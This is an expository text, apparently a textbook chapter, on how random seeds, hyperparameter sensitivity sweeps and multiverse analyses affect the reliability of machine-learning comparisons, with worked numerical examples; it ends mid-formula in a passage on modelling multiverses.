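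In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but ranged from 89.01% for the worst seed to 90.83% for the best. A normal distribution would produce roughly these extremes in 10,000 draws, so they can be explained without a special class of lucky seeds. In longer runs with 500 seeds, the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had levelled off. On ImageNet, 50 seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but all the runs started from the same pretrained weights, which probably reduced the variation.

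Picard suggests that researchers can select lucky seeds without meaning to. Each time they adjust a model and run it again, they also draw new random numbers, so the score can rise even if the adjustment does nothing. Major vision conferences together receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers tend to prefer the highest scores. Picard therefore suspects that many published results are somewhat overstated, though the experiment did not measure this.

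A standard deviation of 0.23 points is also smaller than the uncertainty from the test set. An accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10's standard 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.3 points, so a new set of test images would probably change the score more than a new seed would.

On five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of chance at a time, with 200 runs for each, and kept the others fixed. Resampling the training and test data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. They also repeated whole hyperparameter searches 20 times, with 200 trials each, and found that the choice of hyperparameters added about as much variance as the initial weights did.

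Averaging over initial weights alone therefore leaves much of the uncertainty in place. Let $V$ be the variance of one run's score when some choices stay fixed, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between runs that share those choices. The average of $k$ runs then has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

More runs shrink only the first term. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505$V$, slightly higher than the 0.5$V$ for two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Averaging up to 100 runs that varied only the initial weights was never more precise than averaging about two runs that varied everything, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except that search gave the precision of between two and 100 fully varied runs, depending on the task, and took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070.

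### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team trains each method with five seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{5} + \frac{1^2}{5}} = 0.63.$$

A gap of 1 point is then only 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 2.5, which is weak evidence that either method is better. If the true gap is 1 point, an ordinary significance test with five seeds per method will detect it only about 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 17 seeds per method. With one run each, the standard error is 1.4 points, so even the team's original 2-point gap (84% against 82%) would be weak evidence.

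Researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. With three seeds, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one, so a small error bar may be due to chance.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest counting an improvement as meaningful if one method beats the other in at least 75% of random pairs of runs. A gap of one standard deviation just qualifies, at 76%. They calculate that reliably detecting an advantage of this size takes 29 pairs of runs. In their simulations, comparing single runs by a fixed threshold produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

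Few researchers have the resources for 29 runs of a large model. In one set of experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds for models with up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three for those with 163 and 431 million. It used a single run for one of its models with 7 billion parameters.

Evidence on whether larger models vary less across seeds is mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that, for language models trained to write code, the standard deviation at the end of training was at most about 0.5 points with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 with 7 billion. Each figure comes from three seeds, too few to establish a difference of that size. Dufour and colleagues found that the spread stayed at roughly 1–2% of the average FID for all four sizes of image generator they trained.

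### Sampling new answers or training a new model

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine language models on three mathematics benchmarks with 20 sampling seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but 15 looks too high, because the standard deviation of a model's score on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. Their ten-seed results for ten small models on the 30-question competition have standard deviations between 3.3 and 7.7 points. These are still large, partly because each question is worth 3.3 points. The researchers recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small.

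They then tested models that other teams had tried to improve with reinforcement learning, starting from a small DeepSeek model called R1-Distill. The starting model averaged 28.7% on the competition. The three OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of them a significant improvement. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% and was the only model built on the small R1-Distill to improve robustly across benchmarks. Each of these models came from a single training run, so testing with ten sampling seeds can show that DeepScaleR is a better model but not that repeating its training would produce another as good.

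Evaluation noise is smaller on longer tests. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) ran a 200-task benchmark five times per model and found standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. *DERELAB* (2026) drew new sets of reasoning questions with 20 seeds and tested eight models on each set. More than 94% of the variance in accuracy was common to all the draws. This share depends partly on how different the models and tasks are, so it would be lower for closely matched models.

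Sampling more answers from one model does not measure variation in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared several training recipes before checking how much results varied between runs of the same recipe. The researchers repeated one recipe with only the seed changed, always taking the model's most probable next word so that sampling added no variance. Training variance was about twice the sampling variance usually used for error bars. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to detect.

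Dufour and colleagues found an even larger imbalance in image generation. They trained 25 networks and generated ten sets of images from each. FID had a standard deviation of 0.44 between networks but only 0.14 between sets from the same network. Generating more images would reduce only the variation between sets.

They also varied each source of training randomness separately. The standard deviation was 0.34 for the noise this kind of training adds at every step, 0.29 for initial weights and 0.22 for data order. When all three varied, it was 0.44, less than the 0.50 expected if the sources were independent. The sources therefore overlap, and fixing one would reduce the total by less than its separate figure suggests.

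### Crossing configurations with seeds

All the runs so far show how much chance matters at particular settings. To compare that with the effect of the settings, researchers can use a crossed design, in which they train every configuration with every seed. Suppose the team tries three learning rates with four seeds and gets these accuracies:

| Learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
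|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 82 |
| 0.003 | 83 | 85 | 83 | 85 | 84 |
| Mean | 81 | 82 | 82 | 83 | 82 |

A single row shows the noise at only one learning rate, and a single column mixes the effect of the learning rate with noise. For example, the two lower rates tie with seed 1, but the two higher rates tie with seed 3.

In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) trained nine combinations of network and dataset with one seed each, which they name as a primary limitation. Their 18-layer network reached 78.6% on CIFAR-10 and their 34-layer network 76.8%, but one run of each can't show whether depth or chance caused the difference.

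Reveron-Fonseca's study shows that a single comparison can mislead even when it uses many seeds. A network with memory beat one without by 25 points on a simulated navigation task, with 30 seeds for each, so chance was not a plausible explanation. But the network with memory was also larger and could keep track of time, which mattered because each attempt had a time limit. In a second experiment, a network without memory came within 3.3 points when it had the same size and received the time as an input.

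To split the variance in the table, write the score of configuration $c$ with seed $s$ as

$$y_{cs} = \mu + a_c + b_s + e_{cs},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_c$ is the effect of the configuration, $b_s$ is the effect of the seed and $e_{cs}$ is the remainder. The calculation has four steps:

1. Square each row mean's distance from 82 and add up, which gives 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Multiply by the four seeds and divide by one less than the number of rows. The result, 16, is the mean square for configurations.
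2. Do the same for the columns: (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) × 3 / 3 = 2.
3. Subtract the overall mean and the row and column effects from every score. The squares of the remainders add up to 6. Divide by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 to get 1.
4. Remove the part of the first two mean squares that noise would produce anyway. The variance is (16 − 1)/4 = 3.75 for configurations, (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 for seeds and 1 for the remainder.

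The learning rate therefore accounts for about 74% of the variance in this example. Sensitivity sweeps extend this analysis by dividing the share of variance due to configurations among individual hyperparameters.

The remaining variation includes both noise and any tendency for a seed to suit one learning rate better than another. Separating them requires repeated measurements for each combination of seed and learning rate, but retraining with the same seed may reproduce the same score. Reveron-Fonseca solved a similar problem by testing each trained network three more times on every map, using new sampling seeds.

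The share of variance due to evaluation noise depended strongly on the metric. With the final success rate, about ten seeds per method would be enough to detect a gap of 10 points. With a yes-or-no measure of whether the network had learned the task, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance, and detecting the same gap would take about a hundred seeds per method.

An average over all results can also hide cases where the seed matters a lot. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models' grasp of grammar in 34 × 96 combinations of phenomenon and configuration, with three seeds for each. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but in a tenth of the combinations the gap was at least 0.160.

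### Using the same seeds for both methods

Researchers can often make a comparison more precise by giving both methods the same list of seeds and comparing them pair by pair. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference within a pair is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

In the five-seed example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 0.63 to 0.45. The gap of 1 point is then 2.2 standard errors, but with only five pairs that still gives a p-value of about 0.09. (Bouthillier and colleagues' appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$, but it is the variances that add.)

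Pairing helps only if the shared seed affects both methods in a similar way. A seed that fixes the data split usually does, because an easy test set raises both scores. A seed that sets the initial weights may not if the two networks have different structures, because the same random numbers are assigned to unrelated weights. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing even in doubtful cases because it does little harm.

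### Treating the seed as something to tune

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues that the seed is a hyperparameter that researchers should tune like any other. Researchers who try only one seed will underestimate the best model a method can produce. Of 85 language-processing papers Bethard examined, 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed. Bethard considers both practices risky, although Reimers and Gurevych had recommended a form of the second as an improvement on single scores.

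Tuning the seed makes sense for someone who needs one good model, provided that they compute the final score on a fresh test set. It is harder to justify when the goal is to support a claim about a method. A good learning rate often works on similar problems, and nearby values usually work too. But Bethard acknowledges that there is no intuitive reason why one seed should be better than another, so a lucky seed gives little guidance to anyone who changes the data or the code.

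Dufour and colleagues found that a seed can easily lose its advantage. They tuned guidance, which controls how strongly the generator follows the requested image category, separately for each combination of training and sampling seed. This moved 8 of the 25 networks at least five places in the ranking, though the networks themselves did not change. Early scores also poorly predicted which seeds would do best after two million training steps, so a researcher could not reliably save compute by stopping runs that scored poorly early on.

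Bethard raises a stronger objection to varying only the seed. Those runs show only a small part of what a method can do, because every other hyperparameter stays the same. For claims about a whole family of models, Bethard recommends varying all the hyperparameters along with the seed. Random search can do this without extra computation by drawing a new seed for every configuration, but with only one run per configuration, researchers cannot tell how much of the variation came from the seeds.

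## Sensitivity sweeps: how far a result moves when settings move

A sensitivity analysis uses every score from a hyperparameter search, not only the best, to measure how far a result moves when settings change and to identify which settings move it most. The findings depend heavily on which configurations the researchers run.

### Three ways to choose configurations

The design that takes the fewest runs changes one setting at a time. The team would pick a base configuration, try the four other learning rates, return to the base, and do the same for the three other batch sizes and the two other weight decays. That takes 10 runs, compared with 60 for the full grid. With six settings of five values each, changing one at a time takes 25 runs, compared with 15,625 for the full grid.

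A space-filling sample spreads a fixed number of configurations over the whole search space. Researchers often take the points from a quasi-random sequence, such as Sobol or Halton, which leaves fewer clumps and gaps than independent random draws. Sixty such runs would test 60 different learning rates, whereas the team's grid tests five learning rates 12 times each.

Even a small sweep needs enough seeds. *RE-SAC* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method for controlling bus fleets, varied five hyperparameters one at a time on two simulated robots, with five seeds each. On one robot, the average return was 6,829 with an ensemble of 10 networks and 7,012 with 20. Both standard deviations were above 8,500, so the sweep cannot show which size is better.

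More seeds would not help a one-at-a-time sweep to find settings that work only in combination, as a larger batch and a higher learning rate can. Suppose the team gets these accuracies:

| Learning rate | Batch size 64 | Batch size 256 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| 0.003 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Mean | 81 | 81 | 81 |

From the top-left configuration, raising only the learning rate lowers the score by two points, and raising only the batch size lowers it by four. The sweep ends there, so the team keeps its base configuration and never tries the best one, which changes both settings. The settings interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

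*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports a one-at-a-time sweep in which the algorithm failed when a setting called $k$ was 10. The researchers then looked at more configurations and found quite a few that worked well with $k = 10$. The failure came from the other settings, which they had chosen to suit $k = 5$.

### Main and total effects

A full grid shows how much of the variation comes from each setting alone and how much from interactions. Let $Y$ be the score when every setting $X_i$ takes a random value from its list, independently of the others. The main effect of setting $i$, also called its first-order Sobol index, is

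$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To calculate it, average the scores for each value of $X_i$ and see how much those averages vary. The total effect also counts every interaction that involves the setting. If $X_{-i}$ stands for all the settings except $i$, it is

$$T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-i}]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

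the share of variance that remains unexplained when every other setting is known. For the table:

1. The four scores differ from the overall mean by 1, −3, −1 and 3. The average of the squares, 5, is the total variance.
2. The means for the two learning rates are 80 and 82, which have a variance of 1. The main effect of the learning rate is 1/5, or 20%.
3. The means for the two batch sizes are equal, so batch size has a main effect of zero.
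4. The remaining 80% is the interaction. The total effect is therefore 100% for the learning rate and 80% for batch size.

Batch size has no main effect even though changing it moves accuracy by four points in either row. A team that ranked settings by main effect might fix the batch size at 64 and never get above 82%.

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) extends this calculation to any number of settings by writing the score as a sum of separate functions:

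$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

Each function averages to zero over each of its settings, so their variances add up to the total variance. In a space-filling sample, few runs share the same value of a setting, so researchers fit a model that predicts the score from the settings and then decompose its predictions. Errors in that model carry over into the estimated effects.

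The total effects in the example add up to 180% because both include the interaction. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (Aung, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Shapley effects, which always add up to 100%. A setting's Shapley effect is the extra variance it explains, averaged over every order in which one could learn the settings' values. The learning rate explains 20% if it comes first and 100% if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 60%. Batch size explains nothing if it comes first and 80% if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 40%.

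Aung and colleagues applied this to three small networks, with full grids of about 300 to 400 configurations. Most settings had only two values, too few to reveal a peak between them. They also trained each configuration only once. In such a grid, nearly all the seed noise looks like interaction between settings. Shapley effects divide this noise among the settings, so a setting with no influence can still appear to have some.

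### Importance depends on the region

All these measures also depend on the range of values tested. If the team added a learning rate so high that training fails, the learning rate would explain most of the variance.

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, show how large this problem can be. They trained language models on a small collection of Arabic text, mostly with English text mixed in, and asked whether the mix or the hyperparameters had more influence on the loss for Arabic. Their grid for each model size had seven mixes and 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For the largest model, with 1.43 billion parameters, the answer depended on which of the 25 combinations they included:

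| Hyperparameter combinations included | Variance explained by the mix |
|---|---|
| Smallest box around the best combination | 89% |
| Smallest box around the transferred combination | 24% |
| All within 12% of the best average loss | 87% |
| All within 14% of the best average loss | 52% |
| All 25 | 19% |
| All except five outliers | 55% |

The transferred combination was tuned on a model about a tenth of the size and rescaled with a standard formula. If each box extends one step in every direction the grid allows, the two boxes have four of their six combinations in common, so changing the other two was enough to cut the share from 89% to 24%.

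The most relevant figure depends on what someone knows before training. Drawing a box around the best combination, or keeping only combinations within 12% of the best loss, requires having already searched the grid. Someone about to train a large model for the first time knows only the transferred settings, so the 24% figure is the most relevant to them. Interactions and noise together accounted for about half the variance in that box.

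A share of variance also does not show how large the differences in results are. With mixed data, the transferred settings gave a loss only 0.5% above the best from a full search at that size.

The settings also interacted much more strongly in the largest model. In the 380-million-parameter model, the main effects of the mix, learning rate and weight decay explained 84% of the variance over the full grid. In the largest model they explained only 12%, while the interaction between learning rate and weight decay by itself explained 24%. Jeha and colleagues warn that tuning these two settings one after the other at that size could miss the best pair by several percent.

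### AlgoPerf: one configuration for nine tasks

A configuration that works well for one task may fail on another. The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how quickly a training algorithm brings a given model to a target score on fixed hardware. It has nine workloads, each a dataset with a model, and the tasks include predicting ad clicks, speech recognition and translation. In the self-tuning track, an entry must use the same configuration for all nine workloads, except for the batch size.

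In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the latest results for 13 entries. The winner, a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, reached the target on only six of the nine workloads. To find out why it is so hard to choose a single configuration, they swept four optimisers: NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum), Muon, AdEMAMix and DiLoCo, which adds an outer step after every 50 to 150 AdamW steps. They drew 100 configurations per optimiser from a Halton sequence and ran all of them on every workload.

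Their importance index compares the values of a hyperparameter in the best 10% of runs with its values in all runs:

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \frac{W_1\left(P_{\text{top}}, P_{\text{all}}\right)}{\theta_{\max} - \theta_{\min}}.$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The learning rate consistently ranked among the top two hyperparameters, and most of the algorithms were also sensitive to momentum.

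Kasimbeg and colleagues read a high index as a sign that a hyperparameter needs precise tuning, but it can also result from an off-centre search range. Suppose the sampled values are spread evenly over the range. The index is 0.25 if all the best runs have the middle value, but also if they are spread evenly over the upper half, where tuning would be easy. The top 10% contains only ten runs, so a hyperparameter that makes no difference would have an index of about 0.1 by chance.

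The range of good learning rates can differ widely between workloads, even with the same optimizer. For NAdamW, the best 5% of configurations for two speech-recognition models used almost entirely different learning rates, although both models train on the same recordings. For AdEMAMix, the best range for reconstructing medical scans did not overlap with the ranges for two other workloads.

To measure the cost of sharing a configuration, Kasimbeg and colleagues gave each run a speed score $S_w(c)$, the time budget for workload $w$ divided by the time that configuration $c$ took to reach the target. A score of 2 means that it needed half the budget. For runs that missed the target they extrapolated the learning curve, and gave a score of zero if the projected time was more than twice the budget. Retention is the score of the best shared configuration as a fraction of the score with separate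 tuning:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\max_c \frac{1}{9}\sum_w S_w(c)}{\frac{1}{9}\sum_w \max_c S_w(c)}.$$

| | NAdamW | DiLoCo | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared configuration | 0.989 | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.583 |
| Best configuration for each workload | 1.509 | 1.279 | 1.973 | 1.403 |
| Retention | 65.5% | 61.4% | 47.0% | 41.5% |
| Failure rate | 70% | 1% | 71% | 85% |

Muon is clearly the fastest when each workload has its own configuration, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when all nine share one. Either could be the better choice, depending on how much tuning the user can do.

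Noise also lowers retention. The numerator is based on one setting, chosen by its average score over nine workloads, while the denominator is based on nine settings, each chosen by a single score. Single scores vary more than averages, so choosing by them adds more selection bias. Retention would be below 100% even for an optimiser that never needed separate tuning.

The comparison is much weaker for failure rate, the share of configurations with an average score of 0.20 or less. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe DiLoCo as the most robust of the four and note that optimisers with more hyperparameters naturally fail more often. But the search spaces had very different widths. DiLoCo's learning rate varied only between 0.0003 and 0.001, NAdamW's between 0.00001 and 0.005, and AdEMAMix's between 0.00001 and 0.1. A narrow range around good values would give almost any optimiser a low failure rate.

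The success threshold affects the ranking too, because an entry gets no credit for narrowly missing a target. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to fourth and AdEMAMix from twelfth to second. With targets 12% easier, Muon was first. The entries' scores were more stable than their ranks. The same percentage change also saves much more time on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, a baseline entry needed 5% of its original time on click prediction but 75% on language modelling.

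Muon had two entries, one in sixth place and one in tenth, which differed in software framework, in how they divided the work among processors, and in hyperparameters. Kasimbeg and colleagues scored all four combinations of the last two factors within one framework:

| | Work repeated on every processor | Work divided among processors |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters of the tenth-placed entry | 0.297 | 0.314 |
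| Hyperparameters of the sixth-placed entry | 0.383 | 0.423 |

Applying the earlier formulas to these scores gives a main effect of 91% for the hyperparameters and 8% for the division of work, with 1% left for the interaction. Most of the difference between the two entries therefore came from tuning.

### The AdEMAMix entry that behaved like AdamW

The second-place entry on the main leaderboard was nominally AdEMAMix, which phases in its second, slower average of past gradients over a warm-up period. Its warm-up was set to 500,000 steps, but the workloads were designed to run for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the slow average never had a meaningful influence, and that the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

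Another entry used AdEMAMix as intended, with a warm-up lasting 60% of each workload's planned length. It came twelfth, scoring 0.246 against 0.519. On language modelling it was faster than the second-place entry, reaching the target in 27% of the time budget rather than 38%, but it reached only two other targets. A reader who saw only the leaderboard could have credited second place to the slow average. Comparing the second-place entry with an otherwise identical one without the slow average would have revealed the mistake, because the two would have scored almost the same.

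Default settings from the literature can be just as misleading. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested methods that set their own learning rate on eight AlgoPerf workloads. With published defaults, only one method reached any target, and only on one workload. They then tried 200 quasi-random configurations of the remaining hyperparameters. With the best settings shared across workloads, two methods reached four or five targets, but neither was clearly better than AdamW or NAdamW after a search of the same size. In both AlgoPerf studies, the shared configurations were chosen and scored on the same workloads, so they would probably do somewhat worse on a new one.

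### A sensitivity measure for reinforcement learning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed a measure that uses the same two quantities as retention but subtracts them. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be an algorithm's score in environment $e$ with hyperparameters $h$, rescaled so that environments are comparable. For a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, the sensitivity is

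$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h).$$

Measuring sensitivity as a difference instead of a ratio can change which algorithm looks most sensitive. In the AlgoPerf table, AdEMAMix has the lowest retention, but Muon has the largest difference (1.05, against 0.82 for AdEMAMix). The algorithm that looks least sensitive is NAdamW by retention and DiLoCo by difference.

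Adkins and colleagues used their measure to study PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and six ways of normalising its inputs or internal estimates. People often recommend such normalisation because it is supposed to make tuning easier. The study tested each of the seven versions, plain PPO and the six variants, with 625 hyperparameter settings in five simulated robot environments. It repeated each combination 200 times, making more than 4.3 million runs in total.

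None of the six variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Three of them normalise the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the average one. All three scored higher than plain PPO when tuned separately for each environment, but they were also more sensitive. For two of them, sensitivity rose by more than performance did, so, by the formula, their best shared setting scored lower than plain PPO's. Those two variants are therefore an improvement only if the user tunes them for each environment.

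Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs careful tuning of a single hyperparameter and the other needs tuning of dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore also report the minimum number of hyperparameters a user must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. The ranking of PPO and one of its variants changed with the number of hyperparameters the researchers tuned.

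Both measures depend on the choice of environments, the spacing of the grid and the method of rescaling scores. Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding environments in which every setting does well. Their results mostly held when they left out each environment in turn.

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, go further and treat the hyperparameters as part of the algorithm. They compared variants of another algorithm, SAC, in about 27,000 runs on 14 tasks and examined the whole distribution of scores. They drew all the configurations from a Sobol sample around settings tuned for standard SAC alone. Because this favours standard SAC, the result that one variant, trained on longer stretches of stored experience, beat it is more convincing. The variants that failed to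 beat it might have done better if the sample had been centred on settings tuned for them.

Measuring transfer between tasks also takes many seeds. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) applied settings tuned on one small game to others. PPO often collapsed, while the peak performance of DQN, an older algorithm, hardly changed. SAC sometimes did better on a game with settings tuned for another game than with settings tuned for that one. Without noise, this should be impossible if the search for each game covered the same configurations, and the researchers acknowledge that three seeds per configuration were not enough.

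The most important setting can change from task to task. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* reports that the importance of the learning rate varied substantially between datasets. In the same study, the best 10% of trials had values near the edge of a search range about as often as all trials did, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

### How to read a sweep in an appendix

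Many papers that propose a method have an appendix in which the researchers vary a few settings, find that the score changes little, and call the method robust. That may be true of the score, but readers usually want to know whether the method's advantage over the baseline is robust. Suppose the team reports the second column of this table:

| Learning rate | New method | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
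| 0.0003 | 84 | 82 | +2 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 83 | 85 | −2 |

The new method's accuracy stays within one point, but its advantage over the other method changes sign. Conversely, if both methods lost ten points at the highest learning rate, the new method would look fragile even though its advantage stayed the same. To find out whether an advantage is stable, researchers have to measure the difference between the two methods at each setting.

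In some appendices, the score changes with the settings. *TRACED* (2025), which presents a method for designing training environments, tests different values of two weights. In one maze the success rate ranged from 0.94 to 0.00, and the setting that scored 0.94 there had the lowest score in another maze. Yet the paper describes performance as consistently strong across a wide range of both weights. Each alternative setting had only one seed, so some of the variation may be chance. The maze results are also reported without a baseline.

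A fixed baseline score is a reasonable reference for a setting that only the new method has. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) tests its method with four choices of starting values for one component and compares the results with the strongest baseline, which had a win rate of 63.1%. The method reached 72.9% with the selected values, 71.7% and 68.4% with two alternatives, and 62.3% with the last, which is below the baseline. These results show fairly well how far a user can change that component before the advantage disappears, but not whether the baseline would have passed 63.1% with other settings of its own.

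Differences between methods can shrink a great deal when settings are tuned less specifically to each task. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods that search for drug-like molecules. On two tasks that called for binding to one protein site but not another, ChemLlama averaged 5.81 and Saturn 3.98 when each used its best settings for each task. With settings chosen on the other task, ChemLlama dropped to 4.09 and Saturn stayed at 3.98. ChemLlama still led on three new tasks, with 4.41 against 3.37. On another type of task, ChemLlama led GenMol with task-specific settings (10.47 against 10.13) but trailed it with shared ones (8.99 against 9.44), although the confidence intervals overlapped.

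One way to test how the difference between two methods depends on their shared settings is to draw configurations of those settings at random, run both methods on each with the same seed, and report all the differences. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate of how often the new method wins. If it won 21 of them, its true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

Identical settings would be unfair to methods such as LoRA and PiSSA, which need different learning rates. Researchers should instead tune the learning rate separately for each method, then compare the tuned scores at each value of the setting being studied. The team could do this for batch size without further training, because its two grids contain 15 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each method at each of the four batch sizes. It can take the best score from each set of 15 and plot the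 difference between the methods at each batch size.

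## Multiverse analyses of machine-learning claims

Plotting the difference between two methods at each batch size shows how a claim depends on that one choice. A multiverse analysis covers all the choices that could reasonably change the claim. Researchers list those choices and the defensible options for each. They then repeat the study under every combination of options (each called a universe), or a sample of them, and report all the results.

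A multiverse analysis runs many configurations, as tuning does, but keeps every result instead of only the best one. A sensitivity sweep usually varies a few hyperparameters and records a score. A multiverse analysis can also vary the dataset, the metric or the rule for excluding failed runs, and it records the result that the claim is about, such as how far the new method beats the baseline.

### The worked case from psychology

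Psychologists introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 by re-analysing two published surveys, of 275 and 502 women. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious in the fertile part of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. The effect was significant in both surveys (p = .012 and p = .004).

To get from questionnaires to p-values, the original researchers had to decide who counted as fertile, who counted as single and whom to leave out. The re-analysis took its alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where it could:

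| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high or low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 2 in the first survey, 3 in the second |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

That makes 180 combinations for the first survey and 270 for the second. In each survey, 60 combinations were self-contradictory, which left 120 universes for the first and 210 for the second.

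The effect on religiosity was significant in only 7 of the 120 universes for the first survey and in 88 of the 210 for the second. If there were no effect, about 6 of 120 would be significant on average. But the universes reuse the same women's answers, so their results are correlated and the count can't serve as a significance test.

The multiverse also showed that some of the fragility came from one answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. For social political attitudes, which the second survey also covered, the effect was nearly always significant when women who chose this answer counted as single and not significant when they counted as being in relationships. A clearer question would have removed this choice and left 40 universes for the first survey and 70 for the second.

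### Reading a specification curve

The psychologists who popularised the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" later developed the specification curve, now a common way to display a multiverse. It sorts the results by size and plots them above a chart of the options behind each one. Suppose the team compares its new method with the baseline in eight universes, tuning both methods in each:

| New method minus baseline | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
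|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from last training step | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Score from best training step | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Dataset A | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| Dataset B | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Batch size 64 | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| Batch size 256 | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |

The new method wins in four of the eight universes, and its average advantage over all eight is 0.4 points. But every win comes from taking the score at the best training step. The marks for batch size alternate along the whole curve, so batch size hardly matters. These results would not support a claim of general improvement, but they would give the team a good reason to examine the stopping point. The new method's accuracy may fluctuate more during training, which would give it a higher peak.

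### Modelling a multiverse that is too large to run

A learning rate can take any value in a range, so a machine-learning multiverse may be infinite. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, run a limited number of universes and use a statistical model to predict the others. The researcher supplies a search space and an evaluation function, which turns each universe into the number that the claim is about. The analysis then proceeds as follows:

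1. Run an initial set of configurations from a Sobol sequence.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This surrogate model assumes that similar configurations give similar results. For any configuration, it predicts a result and a variance, which is small near tested configurations and grows further away.
3. Choose the next batch of configurations to reduce the surrogate's uncertainty, and run them.
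4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle the question.

In step 3, the best configuration to add is the $x$ that minimises

$$a(x) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \left[\sigma^2(p;\, X \cup \{x\}) - \sigma^2(p;\, X)\right] dp,$$

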